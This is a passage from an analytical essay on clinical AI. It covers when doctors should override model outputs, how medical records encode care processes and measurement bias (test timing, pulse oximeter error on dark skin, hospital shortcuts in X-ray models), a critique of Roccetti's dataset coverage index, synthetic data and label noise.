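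It is less clear how far the research applies to Maria. Many of the studies gave the clinician and the formula the same facts, so they tested which combines facts better, not whether a doctor at the bedside has facts that the formula lacks. On the other hand, Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse when the facts included interviews, which casts some doubt on the idea that a conversation with the patient will correct the score. The findings are also averages. Even if most exceptions are mistakes, a hospital that banned them all would also ban the justified ones, such as overriding a prediction that the professor will go to the cinema when he has a broken leg.

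### A duty to agree with the software

Some philosophers have described deference to AI as a duty. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) quotes Bjerring and Busch, who wrote in 2021 that a practitioner who honours her epistemic obligation, or duty about what to believe, will "align her medical verdict with that of the superior AI system". But Bjerring and Busch worried that a doctor who met this obligation would violate central principles of patient-centred medicine. They also allowed that a doctor's know-how, which she cannot fully put into words, might help explain why she can be "excused" from following the software.

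Pozzi and colleagues rightly single out the word "excuse", which implies a fault. If doctors need an excuse only when they disagree with the system, their disagreement counts as an error until they prove otherwise. A sign that was never recorded, such as clammy skin, is hard to use as proof because it may be gone by the time anyone reviews the case.

McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022), in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, suggest that some clinicians may feel obligated to bring their judgements into line with AI because it can analyse so much information. They warn that giving AI priority in this way could harm patients' treatment, well-being and rights, and they recommend epistemic humility, an awareness of the limits of what one knows. Whether or not clinicians have such a duty, the feeling is understandable but rests on a poor inference, since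 making a dataset larger does not fill a gap that all its records share.

In *Relational Ethics and Structural Epistemic Injustice of AI in Medicine*, Herzog and Branford (2025) challenge the "proclaimed impending epistemic obligation" to use AI tools as the state of the art in diagnosis. They argue that decision support risks excluding patients and staff from working out together what matters in a patient's life, what good health means and how someone might live with a disease.

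It is easier to defend a duty to use a tool than a duty to follow its output. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues argue in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) that a clinician fails in her professional responsibility if she declines, without justification, to use a tool shown to reduce error in a given task. They add that even when a tool improves accuracy across a population, someone must interpret whether and how its output applies to the particular patient. The calculation for Maria is consistent with both points, since her doctor should start from the model's 5% rather than his own guess and then adjust it for what he has seen.

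### When the doctor and the software disagree

Grote and Berens (2020) discuss a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify a skin lesion differently, with similar confidence. The dermatologist cannot find out how the algorithm reached its answer, so she doesn't know how much weight to give it. Pozzi and colleagues report that Grote and Berens think deferring would seem reasonable, because developers have probably trained and validated the algorithm on several experts' opinions. This is a good argument if everyone has looked at the same picture, since one expert is then disagreeing with several. It is weaker if the patient has just told the dermatologist that the lesion changed last month, because the experts who labelled the pictures may not have had that kind of information about their own cases.

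Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose that a doctor consult another physician whenever she disagrees with the software. Two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility, which neither can do with software. Pozzi and colleagues object that some patients cannot wait and that the second doctor may propose yet another treatment. They also point out that the rule requires no second look when doctor and software agree, although both can be wrong. A second doctor who only reads the file will lack the same information as the model, so she needs to see the patient.

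Many ethical guidelines require that a human be able to overrule the system. Pozzi and colleagues complain that such guidelines leave open when to do so, and that a bad override can hurt people. They cite a 2015 accident at the Alton Towers theme park, where staff overruled a rollercoaster's computerized safety system and five people were seriously injured. They regard the case as a paradigm of the risks of overruling, but acknowledge that there is little documentation of similar incidents with medical AI. They also say that harm to patients from overruling a correct output seems largely under-researched. This is a serious gap, because research on clinical and statistical prediction would lead one to expect such harm.

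In their hypothetical medical case, a 75-year-old patient arrives with sudden shortness of breath, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat, and a scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. The patient has kidney disease and has bled from the gut before. A system called PE-TER recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while Dr. Parker prefers to monitor the patient closely without treatment. Dr. Parker can see that the patient is stable and has heard that the patient fears bleeding after bad experiences with these drugs. PE-TER lacks this information and has only the scan and perhaps the record.

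More evidence would not necessarily end this disagreement. PE-TER's recommendation guards against the clot and Dr. Parker's against a bleed. Even if their probability estimates for each harm matched, the better treatment would depend partly on how much this patient minds each one. A colleague who thinks the dataset contains everything that matters could mistake this difference in values for a factual error by Dr. Parker.

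Pozzi and colleagues think much of the debate goes wrong by asking whether the doctor or the software is the epistemic authority. They use the philosopher Arnon Keren's definition, under which an authority's opinion gives people a reason to disregard other relevant evidence. If PE-TER had that kind of authority, Dr. Parker would have to set aside what she saw, even if she knew that PE-TER didn't have that information. The belief that the data are complete is therefore not the only idea that can stop a doctor from overriding the software.

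They would rather have Dr. Parker treat the output as one piece of evidence among several. In their example, she might settle on a short course of blood thinners, which works because a middle course exists. A surgeon either operates or doesn't, and a compromise between a right treatment and a wrong one may also be wrong. Pozzi and colleagues advise against any standard protocol for disagreements because their sources vary so much. This is reasonable, but Dr. Parker still has to decide how much weight to give each piece of evidence. Where the disagreement is about facts, she can at least use the likelihood ratio to work out what she would need to know.

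### When the output arrives first

All of these positions assume that the doctor has her own opinion. Hanhart and Zohar (2026), in *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, observe that software increasingly delivers a conclusion before the clinician has examined the patient. Doctors usually consult a colleague when in doubt, but the software produces an output for every patient, whether or not anyone asked. A clinician who has not formed her own estimate has nothing to compare that output with.

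In Maria's case, the early output could prevent the disagreement from arising. A doctor who reads "5%" before he meets her has less reason to watch her cross the room or ask about the stairs. If he does neither, he won't find the sign with the ratio of 10, and his notes will be consistent with the model's estimate.

Hanhart and Zohar explain the danger by distinguishing reliance from trust. A clinician who relies on an output uses it but still asks whether it holds for this patient. Trusting it, in a sense they take from Ferrario and colleagues, means relying on it while checking it less. They think clinicians can properly trust developers, regulators and hospitals, who make commitments and can answer for them. The typical error is to extend that trust to an individual output, as if regulatory approval and a hospital contract showed that the software was right about Maria. Van Dijck describes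 dataism as including a similar trust in institutions.

A high confidence score makes it harder for doctors to override a model's mistake. Experienced doctors slow down when something makes them hesitate, but a score of 0.94 can remove the hesitation even if the model is systematically wrong for that type of patient or make of camera. The score measures how a case ranks among the patterns the model has learned, not whether the data capture that case well.

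Hanhart and Zohar sometimes overstate the gap between population and patient. They write that an accuracy figure from a population "entails nothing" about whether the system has classified this patient correctly. They are right if "entails" means "guarantees", but the figure can still be good evidence. One of their examples is a patient with diabetes who has a negative result from IDx-DR, a system that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic damage. In its main trial, IDx-DR detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the condition. A negative result therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.128/0.907, or about 0.14. If 20% of similar patients have the condition, a negative result lowers this patient's risk to about 3%. The doctor should still be more careful if the photograph is barely good enough to use, as it is in their example.

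For training, Hanhart and Zohar propose that junior doctors record their own reading before they see the output, and that a supervisor settle any disagreement. They cite a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) in which clinicians were about equally accurate whether a language model gave its assessment before or after theirs. Hanhart and Zohar take this as a sign that their preferred order does not reduce accuracy. The result also counts against the idea that seeing an output first makes doctors less accurate. But Everett and colleagues offered their results only as a basis for further hypotheses. The trial also used written cases, so it could not have detected whether doctors failed to look at the patient and missed a sign such as clammy skin.

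### Reasons that never reach the system

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, consider patients and institutions as well as doctors. The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about automated weapons, and its proponents think that such control requires more than a person with the power to intervene. The version Pozzi and Santoni de Sio use has two conditions, tracking and tracing, and their paper is about tracking. The tracking condition requires the whole arrangement of software, people and rules to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that its behaviour changes when those reasons change. The tracing condition requires at least one person in the arrangement to understand what the software can really do and to recognize a moral responsibility for its behaviour.

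The condition applies to the whole arrangement, so the software doesn't need a field for everything. Maria's stairs can still affect what happens to her if she mentions them and her doctor acts on what she says. An override is one way for a reason outside the data to have an effect. If the doctor thinks the record is complete, he can still reject the score, but he won't do so because of Maria's answer. *Beyond the Algorithm* (Mussie, 2026) describes a similar situation, in which practitioners have reasons to question outputs but defer to them because the outputs seem objective. Human oversight may then remain "formally intact while becoming substantively weakened".

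Pozzi and Santoni de Sio argue that tracking fails when patients suffer epistemic injustice, which the philosopher Miranda Fricker defined as a wrong done to someone as a knower. A doctor commits testimonial injustice if he gives a woman's report of pain too little credit because he thinks women exaggerate. Hermeneutical injustice occurs when people lack the concepts to make sense of their experience, as when women had postpartum depression before medicine recognized it. Pozzi and Santoni de Sio describe three constraints that can keep a patient's reasons out of a decision:

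- **Objectification.** Staff treat the patient as a source of data and not as someone who can tell them things. They take Maria's blood and trace her heartbeat but never ask for her account.
- **Capacity.** After repeated dismissals, the patient loses confidence in her own knowledge and eventually the ability to contribute it.
- **Self-silencing.** The patient could explain but holds back because she expects nobody to understand or care. Maria confirms that she has chest pain and leaves it there.

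The last two constraints could also make a dataset look better than it is. If a patient answers only the questions on the form, her record has no blanks and looks complete, even if she had more to say.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio illustrate the argument with NarxCare, American software that scores patients' risk of opioid misuse. They note that doctors who fear legal liability may also feel unable to act on their own reasons. They chose a case in which the patient's account is indispensable, and accept that it may matter less in radiology. They support some of the constraints better than others. On self-silencing, they write only that it is "not too far-fetched to assume" that patients hold back in this way.

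Omeljančiuk and colleagues also make meaningful human control a condition for using clinical AI, but their requirements mainly concern the doctor's position. They want clinical judgement to come first, no forced automation, traceable and explainable outputs, openness with patients, and a clinician who keeps the final authority. These would help a doctor who already has a reason to override the AI. They also want dialogue with the patient to remain the basis of decisions, since a doctor who skips it could have full authority to override the AI but see no reason to do so.

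### Whether the software deserves more credit than the patient

Hummel (2026), in *Privilege Under Review*, replies that critics need evidence before they call something epistemic injustice. On Fricker's account, testimonial injustice involves prejudice, so a doctor who ignores Maria because of automation bias may be making a serious mistake without being prejudiced against her. People can also deserve less credibility on some questions. Hummel cites Morten Fibieger Byskov's example of airline passengers, who have a deep interest in a safe flight, though most know too little to have a say in how to fly the plane.

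Hummel therefore wants to compare the software's accuracy and effect on care with those of the judgement it would replace. If a validated score predicted addiction far better than patients and clinicians could, ignoring their opinion on that question might not be an injustice. He applies the same test to NarxCare and concludes that it does involve injustice, because the scores have accuracy problems and clinicians effectively have to use them. He also denies that meaningful human control automatically rules out epistemic injustice, since people have to weigh justice against other goods, including the benefit to patients.

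His demand for evidence is fair, and it applies to the argument about overrides too. But relative accuracy is the wrong measure for deciding whether a patient has something to add. A hospital can use it to choose between the model and the doctor if only one of them can decide. In the group of 1,000 women, a doctor guessing without the model might do much worse than the model's 1%, yet asking one question about exertion would still separate the women at high risk from the rest. A patient can therefore have relevant knowledge even when the model is more accurate than both her and the doctor, unless the model is nearly perfect.

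The most helpful study would compare the model alone, the doctor alone and the model's estimate after the doctor has amended it, all in the same patients. Researchers would also need to record why the doctor made each change, to find out which kinds of reason improve the estimate and which lead to overconfident overrides like the one in the table.

The choice of reference standard could still bias such a study. Hummel acknowledges that a narrow idea of evidence can exclude patients, and mentions fibromyalgia, which causes persistent symptoms although established tests find nothing. If researchers used those tests to decide who was right, these patients would seem unreliable however accurately they described their pain.

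## Audits that compare medical records with patients

Reasoning alone can establish that a medical record might mislead, but finding out how often records do so requires comparing their entries with an outside source, such as a blood sample, a death or a national registry. That source is often a record too, so the audit's reliability depends on the source's accuracy.

### Tests that doctors order when they are worried

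In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) compared how well the result of a laboratory test and the time a doctor ordered it predict whether a patient will be alive in three years. They studied 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals in the year to July 2006. For each type of test, they built one model from the results and another from the hour, the weekday and the gap since the previous test of that type. Both models also included the patient's age, sex and race. For 174 types of test, at least one of the two models predicted survival better than age, sex and race alone, and for 118 of those (68%) the timing model did better than the results model.

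Of the patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm and 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so having the test at that hour was a worse sign than an abnormal result in the afternoon. For 233 of 272 types of test, simply having had the test was associated with a difference in survival. Tested patients usually did worse, but they did better for 22 types, including cholesterol tests, which doctors at the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups.

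This is informative missingness on a large scale. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 patients have an infection, and doctors order a blood test for 80 of them and for 90 of the 900 others. Of the 170 patients with a result, 47% are infected, although the share among all 1,000 is 10%. A developer who fills each blank with the typical recorded value gives 830 mostly uninfected patients a result typical of a group that is nearly half infected. The lack of a test is a better guide to infection than the filled-in value, since only 20 of those 830 patients (2.4%) are infected.

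Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models crude because they wanted to compare two kinds of information, not to predict survival well. They took survival data from the hospitals' own records, which relied mainly on matching patients to a national file of deaths. Some substances in the blood rise and fall over the day for biological reasons. Nothing in the study suggests that the laboratory results were wrong. The study does count against the assumption that a table of results describes only patients' bodies, because the table also reflects what their doctors thought.

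When a model has learned from the timing of tests, its risk score partly reflects the doctor's own worry. This matters when she is deciding whether to override the model. If she treats the score as independent support for her suspicion, she counts that suspicion twice. A low score may mean only that nobody has been worried enough to order a test yet.

Researchers can make the problem worse by cleaning the data. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services and compared the amount of data in each record with the patient's physical status class, a standard rating given before an operation. Patients in class 4, who have severe disease, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients in class 1. Keeping only patients with "enough" data will therefore exclude many of the healthy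 ones.

Researchers can also mistake the effects of hospital routine for biology. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients that researchers first attributed to the body clock. Later work found that at least part of the rhythm came from staff testing sicker patients more often.

Medical records also omit diagnoses. *Temporal relationship of computed and structured diagnoses in electronic health record data* compared one American health system's diagnosis entries with its own measurements. Of the patients with at least two high blood pressure readings a month or more apart, 39.8% never received a recorded diagnosis of hypertension. The corresponding shares were 21.6% for high cholesterol and 5.2% for diabetes. Two high readings do not prove hypertension, since some people's blood pressure rises when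 they see a doctor. But a developer who assumes that patients without a recorded diagnosis don't have the disease would make far more mistakes about hypertension than about diabetes, even in the same patients' records.

### Oximeters and skin tone

The white cell counts in Boston may all have been correct, but pulse oximeters can give wrong readings, with larger errors for some patients than for others. An oximeter clips onto a finger and uses light to estimate oxygen saturation, the share of haemoglobin carrying oxygen. A sample of arterial blood gives the reference value.

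At the University of Michigan Hospital in 2020, when pulse oximeters showed an oxygen saturation of 92 to 96%, the true value measured in arterial blood was below 88% in 11.7% of readings from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. In older records from intensive care units at 178 American hospitals, the rates were 17.0% and 6.2%. These findings drew wide attention during the pandemic, when hospitals used oximeter readings to help decide who got a bed. The comparisons were limited because they used race as a rough stand-in for skin tone and could include only patients whose doctors had ordered an arterial sample.

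In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured skin colour with an instrument. They tested five fingertip models that the English health service had sent to covid patients at home, taking 11,018 paired readings from 903 intensive care patients. They deliberately recruited more patients with darker skin than a random sample would have contained. At the same true saturation, the oximeters read only 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin.

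That matters because the scheme told patients to seek help at a reading of 94% or below. When the true value was 92% or lower, 1.2% to 26.9% of readings from patients with light skin came out above 94%, depending on the oximeter model. For patients with dark skin, the range was 7.6% to 62.2%. Depending on the model, the oximeters missed low oxygen 2.3 to 7.1 times as often in patients with dark skin as in those with light skin. They also gave patients with dark skin fewer false alarms.

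A small shift can do this because many readings fall close to the cut-off. For example, if readings for patients with a true saturation of 92% scatter around 92.5% with a standard deviation of 2 points, about 23% of them will exceed 94%. If their average rises by 1.5 points, half of them will.

The international standard for oximeters uses one figure for overall error and requires readings from only 10 people, with no rule about their skin tone. Martin and colleagues found that this figure barely reflected the differences they had measured. The US FDA's 2025 draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, proposes stricter testing because of concerns about skin pigmentation. According to Martin and colleagues, the draft recommends at least 150 participants but would still allow a gap of 1.5 points across a range of skin tones slightly wider than the one they compared. An oximeter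 could therefore pass and still miss low oxygen far more often in dark-skinned patients.

Their results may not apply to hospital oximeters, which they did not test, or to people who are well enough to be at home. Only 16% of the arterial values were 92% or lower. However, *Inferential Validity of Digital Health Measures* (2026) reports similar results from a different set of measurements, the OpenOximetry data. Oximeters agreed acceptably with arterial blood on average, but they read at least 90% while the true value was below 90% in 18.9% of observations from people with dark skin, compared with 6.6% for light skin.

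*Towards Enhancing Data Equity in Public Health Data Science* (2025) adds that these errors carry over from bedside readings into population-level datasets. They are hard to remove from the data because a hospital record usually contains the reading and perhaps the patient's race, but seldom a measurement of skin tone or the model of the oximeter. A doctor also cannot use the oximeter to check a reassuring risk score that was calculated from the same reading.

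It is less certain how many treatment decisions the error changes. Black and White patients may receive different care for other reasons, and most studies have linked oximeter error to outcomes without a formal causal analysis, as Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025) point out in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*. They propose a method for isolating the part of a racial difference in ventilation that arises through the oximeter reading. Without such a method, researchers cannot infer the size of the treatment gap from the gap in readings.

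### Models that learned the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) provided one of the best-known demonstrations that a model can learn where an image came from. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, they trained models on X-rays from American hospitals. About 34% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, but only about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A model could distinguish X-rays from the two hospitals almost perfectly.

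Ranking every Mount Sinai patient as higher risk than every patient from the other hospital, without looking at the lungs, would have given an AUC of 0.86 on the combined images. AUC, the usual measure, is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, and it runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect model. A model trained on both hospitals scored above 0.86, but it was less accurate on images from a third hospital.

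DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found the same fault in models that detect covid in radiographs. Developers had often taken their positive and negative images from different collections. The models performed very well on held-out images from those collections and much worse on images from elsewhere. DeGrave and colleagues found that the models relied on lettering and markers at the edges of the images as well as on the lungs.

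In both cases the images were accurate, and the labels could have been too, but the developers had assembled the collection in a way that let a model predict the disease from the hospital or source. This shortcut works equally well on held-back cases, so testing on them cannot reveal the problem. Testing on images from a hospital that contributed no training data can, as long as the same shortcut doesn't work there.

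A model may also fail in a hospital where it once worked, because the patients or routines change. Dataset shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how the University of Michigan Hospital switched off a sepsis alert in April 2020, after the pandemic had changed its patient population and the alert began giving false alarms.

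### Large models of patient histories

Newer models take in whole medical histories. Their developers train them much like language models, but to predict the next event in a patient's record instead of the next word.

Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe one such model, Delphi-2M, in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. They trained it on about 400,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British research project, to predict when a person would develop any of more than 1,000 diseases. It kept much of its accuracy when they tested it, without adjusting it, on 1.9 million people in Denmark, which is good evidence that it had learned more than patterns specific to British record-keeping.

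Shmatko and colleagues report that the model had also learned some of the biases in how its data were collected. Biobank volunteers tend to be healthier than the population. They also had to survive to middle age or later to join, so the data contain almost nobody who died young. The diagnoses came from several sources, including hospitals, family doctors and the participants themselves, and some people's data lacked some of these sources. The model learned the pattern of these gaps. If a disease such as sepsis mostly reaches the data through hospital records, then people who already have hospital records will appear more prone to it.

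Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, trained models on a much larger scale, using records of 118 million patients from Cosmos, a database that the American software company Epic assembles from the hospitals that use its systems. The models predict diagnoses, laboratory results, prescriptions and visits. On most of the 78 evaluation tasks, the largest model did as well as or better than models built for a single task.

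These models also predict when a test will be done. That helps a hospital forecast how many beds it will need, because the forecast is about recorded care, but it is a weakness if a doctor wants to know whether Maria's arteries are narrowed. A model could correctly predict that a woman with her record will go home with the code "chest pain, unspecified" and no further tests. The evaluation compared predictions with later entries in the same database, so it would not reveal diagnoses that doctors tend to miss.

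Most research on clinical AI makes even less use of the order of events. *Beyond Prediction* (Yi, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 85 publications on AI and health records and judged that 68 of them (80%) did not explicitly model time. Explicit reasoning about absent findings, such as a fever that never came or a follow-up that never happened, was relatively rare. The 80% figure probably overstates the problem, because the review included surveys and governance papers, which have no reason to model time. It also relied on published descriptions, which can leave out some of what a system does.

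### Roccetti's comparison with national rates

Roccetti (2026), in *Unlocking the stochastic parrot*, proposes a simple check on coverage. Take the rate of a disease in a study's dataset, I(obs), and the rate in the country, I(ref), and calculate the percentage gap:

δ = |I(ref) − I(obs)| / I(ref) × 100.

He treats a gap of up to roughly 5 or 10% as safe, one of up to 20% as a reason for caution, and anything well above that as a sign that the dataset no longer represents the population. He calls these limits indicative.

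He applies the index to three South Korean studies of covid vaccination. The first used nearly 3 million records and suggested a higher risk of cancer among vaccinated people. Its dataset had 40.78 cancers per 10,000 people, 22% below the national average of 52.46. The unvaccinated group had 33.43 per 10,000, which is 36% below the national average.

Both percentages are correct, but Roccetti compares raw rates, and cancer becomes much more common with age. If the true yearly rate were 20 per 10,000 below the age of 60 and 150 above it, a country with 25% of its people over 60 would have a rate of 52.5. A dataset with 16% over 60 would have 40.8, and one with 10% over 60 would have 33. These invented figures reproduce both of his gaps even though no cancers are missing. But if the study left out people under 20, its raw rate should have been higher than the national one, and the real shortfall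 would be larger than he calculated. He would need rates for each age group to know which is the case.

Roccetti also writes that about 50,000 cancers a year vanished from the dataset, but his own figures don't support that number. The dataset covered fewer than 3 million people, and in a group of that size his gap of 11.68 per 10,000 amounts to about 3,500 cases. If the whole country of 52 million had the dataset's rate, about 60,700 would be missing.

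The second study reported that vitiligo, a disease that causes pale patches of skin, was 2.7 times as common after vaccination. It gave quarterly rates, so Roccetti multiplies them by four to compare them with a yearly national rate of 1.96, which he adjusted to exclude people under 20. For the vaccinated group, the gap is 353%. But if the vaccine caused vitiligo, vaccinated people would have a rate above the national one, so the index cannot distinguish a real effect from a faulty dataset in that group. The unvaccinated group is a fairer test, and its gap of 37% is still well past his limit. He also notes that the vaccinated people were 11 years older on average, which may be a better reason to doubt the result than the index.

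In the third study, vaccination appeared to cut the risk of schizophrenia by more than 70%, which is hard to believe. The vaccinated group had 0.51 new cases per 10,000 in a quarter. Roccetti compares this with a national rate of 2.07 and gets a gap of 75%. But the national rate comes from a study of annual incidence, and this time he does not multiply the quarterly rate by four. Doing so would have given a rate of 2.04 and a gap of just over 1%, well within his safe zone.

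Roccetti's suspicion may still be right, for a different reason. If vaccinated people had 0.231 times the risk of unvaccinated people, as the study reported, the unvaccinated rate should be about 0.51 / 0.231, or 2.2 per quarter. That is about 8.8 a year, more than four times the national rate. The estimate is rough because the study's ratio presumably adjusts for differences between the groups, while the raw rates do not. It suggests that the odd result comes from too many cases in the unvaccinated group, perhaps because people who were becoming mentally ill were less likely to get vaccinated. Roccetti instead concludes that the database had stopped recording real patients.

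| Group | Yearly rate per 10,000 | National rate | Roccetti's gap | Gap using yearly rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, everyone | 40.78 | 52.46 | 22% | 22% |
| Cancer, unvaccinated | 33.43 | 52.46 | 36% | 36% |
| Vitiligo, vaccinated | 8.8 | 1.96 | 353% | 349% |
| Vitiligo, unvaccinated | 2.68 | 1.96 | none given | 37% |
| Schizophrenia, vaccinated | 2.04 | 2.07 | 75% | 1% |
| Schizophrenia, unvaccinated | about 8.8 (inferred) | 2.07 | none given | about 325% |

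Even an accurately measured gap between recorded and actual cases doesn't show that a study's comparison between groups is wrong. If a dataset misses 22% of cancers in both groups, the ratio between the groups stays the same, but if it misses a larger share in one group, the ratio will be wrong. The comparison can also be wrong when the gap is near zero, since missed cases and false ones can cancel out.

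The national rate also comes from a dataset. For cancer, it comes from national cancer statistics, which depend on someone diagnosing and reporting each case. For schizophrenia, it comes from health insurance data, so Roccetti is comparing one set of administrative records with another. He accepts that registries have delays and bureaucratic constraints, but thinks the gaps he found are too large for those to explain. For the vitiligo and schizophrenia cases, he also cites two papers he wrote himself that confirm his findings.

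All three were statistical studies of medical databases, not evaluations of clinical AI, and Roccetti extends his conclusions to AI by analogy. He cites Herzog and Branford's idea of an obligation to defer to algorithms and says that clinicians have to accept such results against their own judgement, but he gives no case of a clinician who did. His paper is therefore weak evidence about overreliance. The check takes little effort and is worth doing before anyone trains a model, provided that the developer compares rates for the same age groups over the same length of time.

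### Modelling the gaps or collecting new data

Agniel and colleagues think researchers should keep using medical records but model the process of care too, with the hour of a test and the time since the last one as separate inputs. For 127 of 210 types of test, a model with both the timing and the results did better than a model with either alone.

*Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a recent model that uses 39 substances measured in blood. Routine blood panels rarely include all 39, so the developers trained a separate model to fill in the missing values. The paper reports that the prediction model could still partly detect which values had been measured, and that the developers ran control analyses to find out how much this contributed to its predictions. They also acknowledge that patients who live longer supply more data.

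This repair makes the model more dependent on local habits. If a 4 am test predicts danger because only worried doctors order one, it will become less predictive when the hospital moves its routine blood tests to 4 am. Agniel and colleagues warn that a model like theirs might be useful only in the two hospitals they studied, and would need updating as care changed. A developer may therefore have to accept less accuracy at one hospital to get a model that works at others.

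Anadria and colleagues prefer to start from the task. They compare the usual practice of using whatever data are available to cooking with whatever is in the fridge, and suggest that developers could instead choose a recipe and then buy the ingredients. In one of their examples, a model associates more family visits with a higher risk of death. The data alone don't explain this, but a developer who knows that nurses encourage visits to very ill patients won't mistake the visits for a cause. Anadria and colleagues don't oppose using existing records, but they want developers to ask how staff produced the data and what the finished system is supposed to do.

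The oximeter study by Martin and colleagues is a good example of purpose-built data, but it took two years and 24 intensive care units to answer one question about five devices. The Swedish computer interviews for chest pain are an easier way to collect such data, because patients enter it themselves during an ordinary visit. But a new question cannot fill gaps in old records, so hospitals that start asking it may wait years before they have enough outcomes to train a model.

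Synthetic data could be a faster solution. A developer trains a program on real records and uses it to generate artificial ones with similar statistics, which can help hospitals share data without exposing patients. Shmatko and colleagues trained a version of Delphi-2M entirely on synthetic histories, and it was only slightly less accurate, so artificial records can preserve much of the information in a large dataset.

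Synthetic records can't add what the original data lacks. In *Synthetic data, synthetic trust*, Koul, Duran and Hernandez-Boussard (2025) imagine a developer who generates 1,000 records from ten Native American patients. If 5% of the real population has some condition, the chance that none of the ten has it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If none does, the thousand artificial patients probably won't either. And if three of the ten have diabetes, software that treats the artificial patients as real will estimate the rate at 30% with a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The true standard error, from ten people, is about 14.5 points. A program that had also learned from other populations could supply some of the missing variety, but this would rely on the assumption that these patients resemble the others.

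Koul and colleagues call the resulting overconfidence "synthetic trust". Their paper is an argument about records in table form, and they did not measure how many clinicians or developers feel such trust. They also warn that models trained repeatedly on artificial data gradually lose rare cases, and they recommend adding fresh real data throughout. One test they suggest is whether a model's sensitivity falls by no more than 5% in under-represented groups. This requires testing the model on real patients from those groups who have the disease, and a sample of ten people may include only one such patient or none.

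## Studies of the labels that models learn from

Even when researchers test a model on real patients, they compare its outputs with labels. The accuracy score therefore measures how often the model agrees with the labels, which may differ from how often it is right about the patients.

A label can go wrong in three ways. Experts may disagree about the answer, so the label depends on whom the developer asked. The label may be a proxy, such as the cost of a patient's care used in place of her need for it. Or it may record someone's opinion when the developer could have found out what happened to the patient. One label can have several of these faults, but they need different remedies, since asking more experts helps with disagreement but doesn't improve a bad proxy.

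### What a score of 95% can mean

Suppose 100 patients each either have a disease or don't, and the label is right for 85 of them. A model's answer matches the label for 95 patients. Let x be the number of patients for whom the label is wrong and the model's answer differs from it. The model is right about those x patients because there are only two possible answers.

| | Label right | Label wrong |
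|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with label | 80 + x | 15 − x |
| Model disagrees with label | 5 − x | x |

The model is right in the top left and bottom right cells, which makes 80 + 2x patients. It disagrees with the label only five times, so x lies between 0 and 5, and the model's true accuracy lies between 80% and 90%. More generally, if the model agrees with the label in a share a of cases and the label is right in a share q, then

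|a + q − 1| ≤ true accuracy ≤ 1 − |a − q|.

So the true accuracy cannot be 95%. A model that was right about all 100 patients would agree with the label on only 85 of them, and so would score lower than this one. To score 95%, the model has to repeat at least ten of the label's 15 mistakes. It could not keep doing that on new patients if the mistakes were random, so they must follow a pattern that the model can learn from its inputs. For example, if doctors at a hospital tend to miss heart disease in women with unusual symptoms, the model can learn to miss it too. A doctor who correctly overrides the model on one of these repeated mistakes will be counted as wrong in any audit that uses the same label.

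### Experts who disagree

Cabitza, Ciucci and Rasoini (2018), in *A giant with feet of clay*, warned early on that developers take labels as fact when doctors would dispute them. In one study they cite, three radiologists looked for leftover stone fragments on the same abdominal X-rays. Their reports differed 52% of the time, and a radiologist who reread the films contradicted the earlier reading 24% of the time.

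Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two people would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two doctors each call 20% of eyes diseased, they will agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of eyes by chance. If they agree on 78%, kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is 0.10/0.32, or about 0.31. Cabitza and colleagues report values of 0.27 to 0.34 among eye-care providers judging diabetic eye disease, and 0.58 to 0.63 among retina specialists. Among pathologists examining biopsies of difficult skin lesions, values range from 0.31 to 0.80. Values from 0.21 to 0.40 are commonly called "fair" agreement, though the statisticians who proposed this convention described their cut-offs as "clearly arbitrary".

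Disagreement also limits how accurate the experts can be. When two people give different answers to a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong. Two doctors who disagree about 22% of eyes can therefore have an average accuracy of at most 89%.

Cabitza and colleagues think it is a conceptual mistake to treat all such cases as misclassified, because competent observers can classify the same thing differently. Their best example is carpal tunnel syndrome, a compressed nerve at the wrist. Orthopaedic surgeons often diagnose it from a physical examination and neurologists from a nerve conduction test, so a model trained on either group's diagnoses learns that group's definition. The argument is less convincing for stone fragments, because a fragment is either present or absent, and a radiologist who changes her mind about the same film must have been wrong one of those times.

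Hospitals often remove any sign that a diagnosis was uncertain before a developer sees the data. The official coding guidelines that Cabitza and colleagues quote told coders to record a diagnosis that was still "probable" or "suspected" at discharge as if the patient had it.

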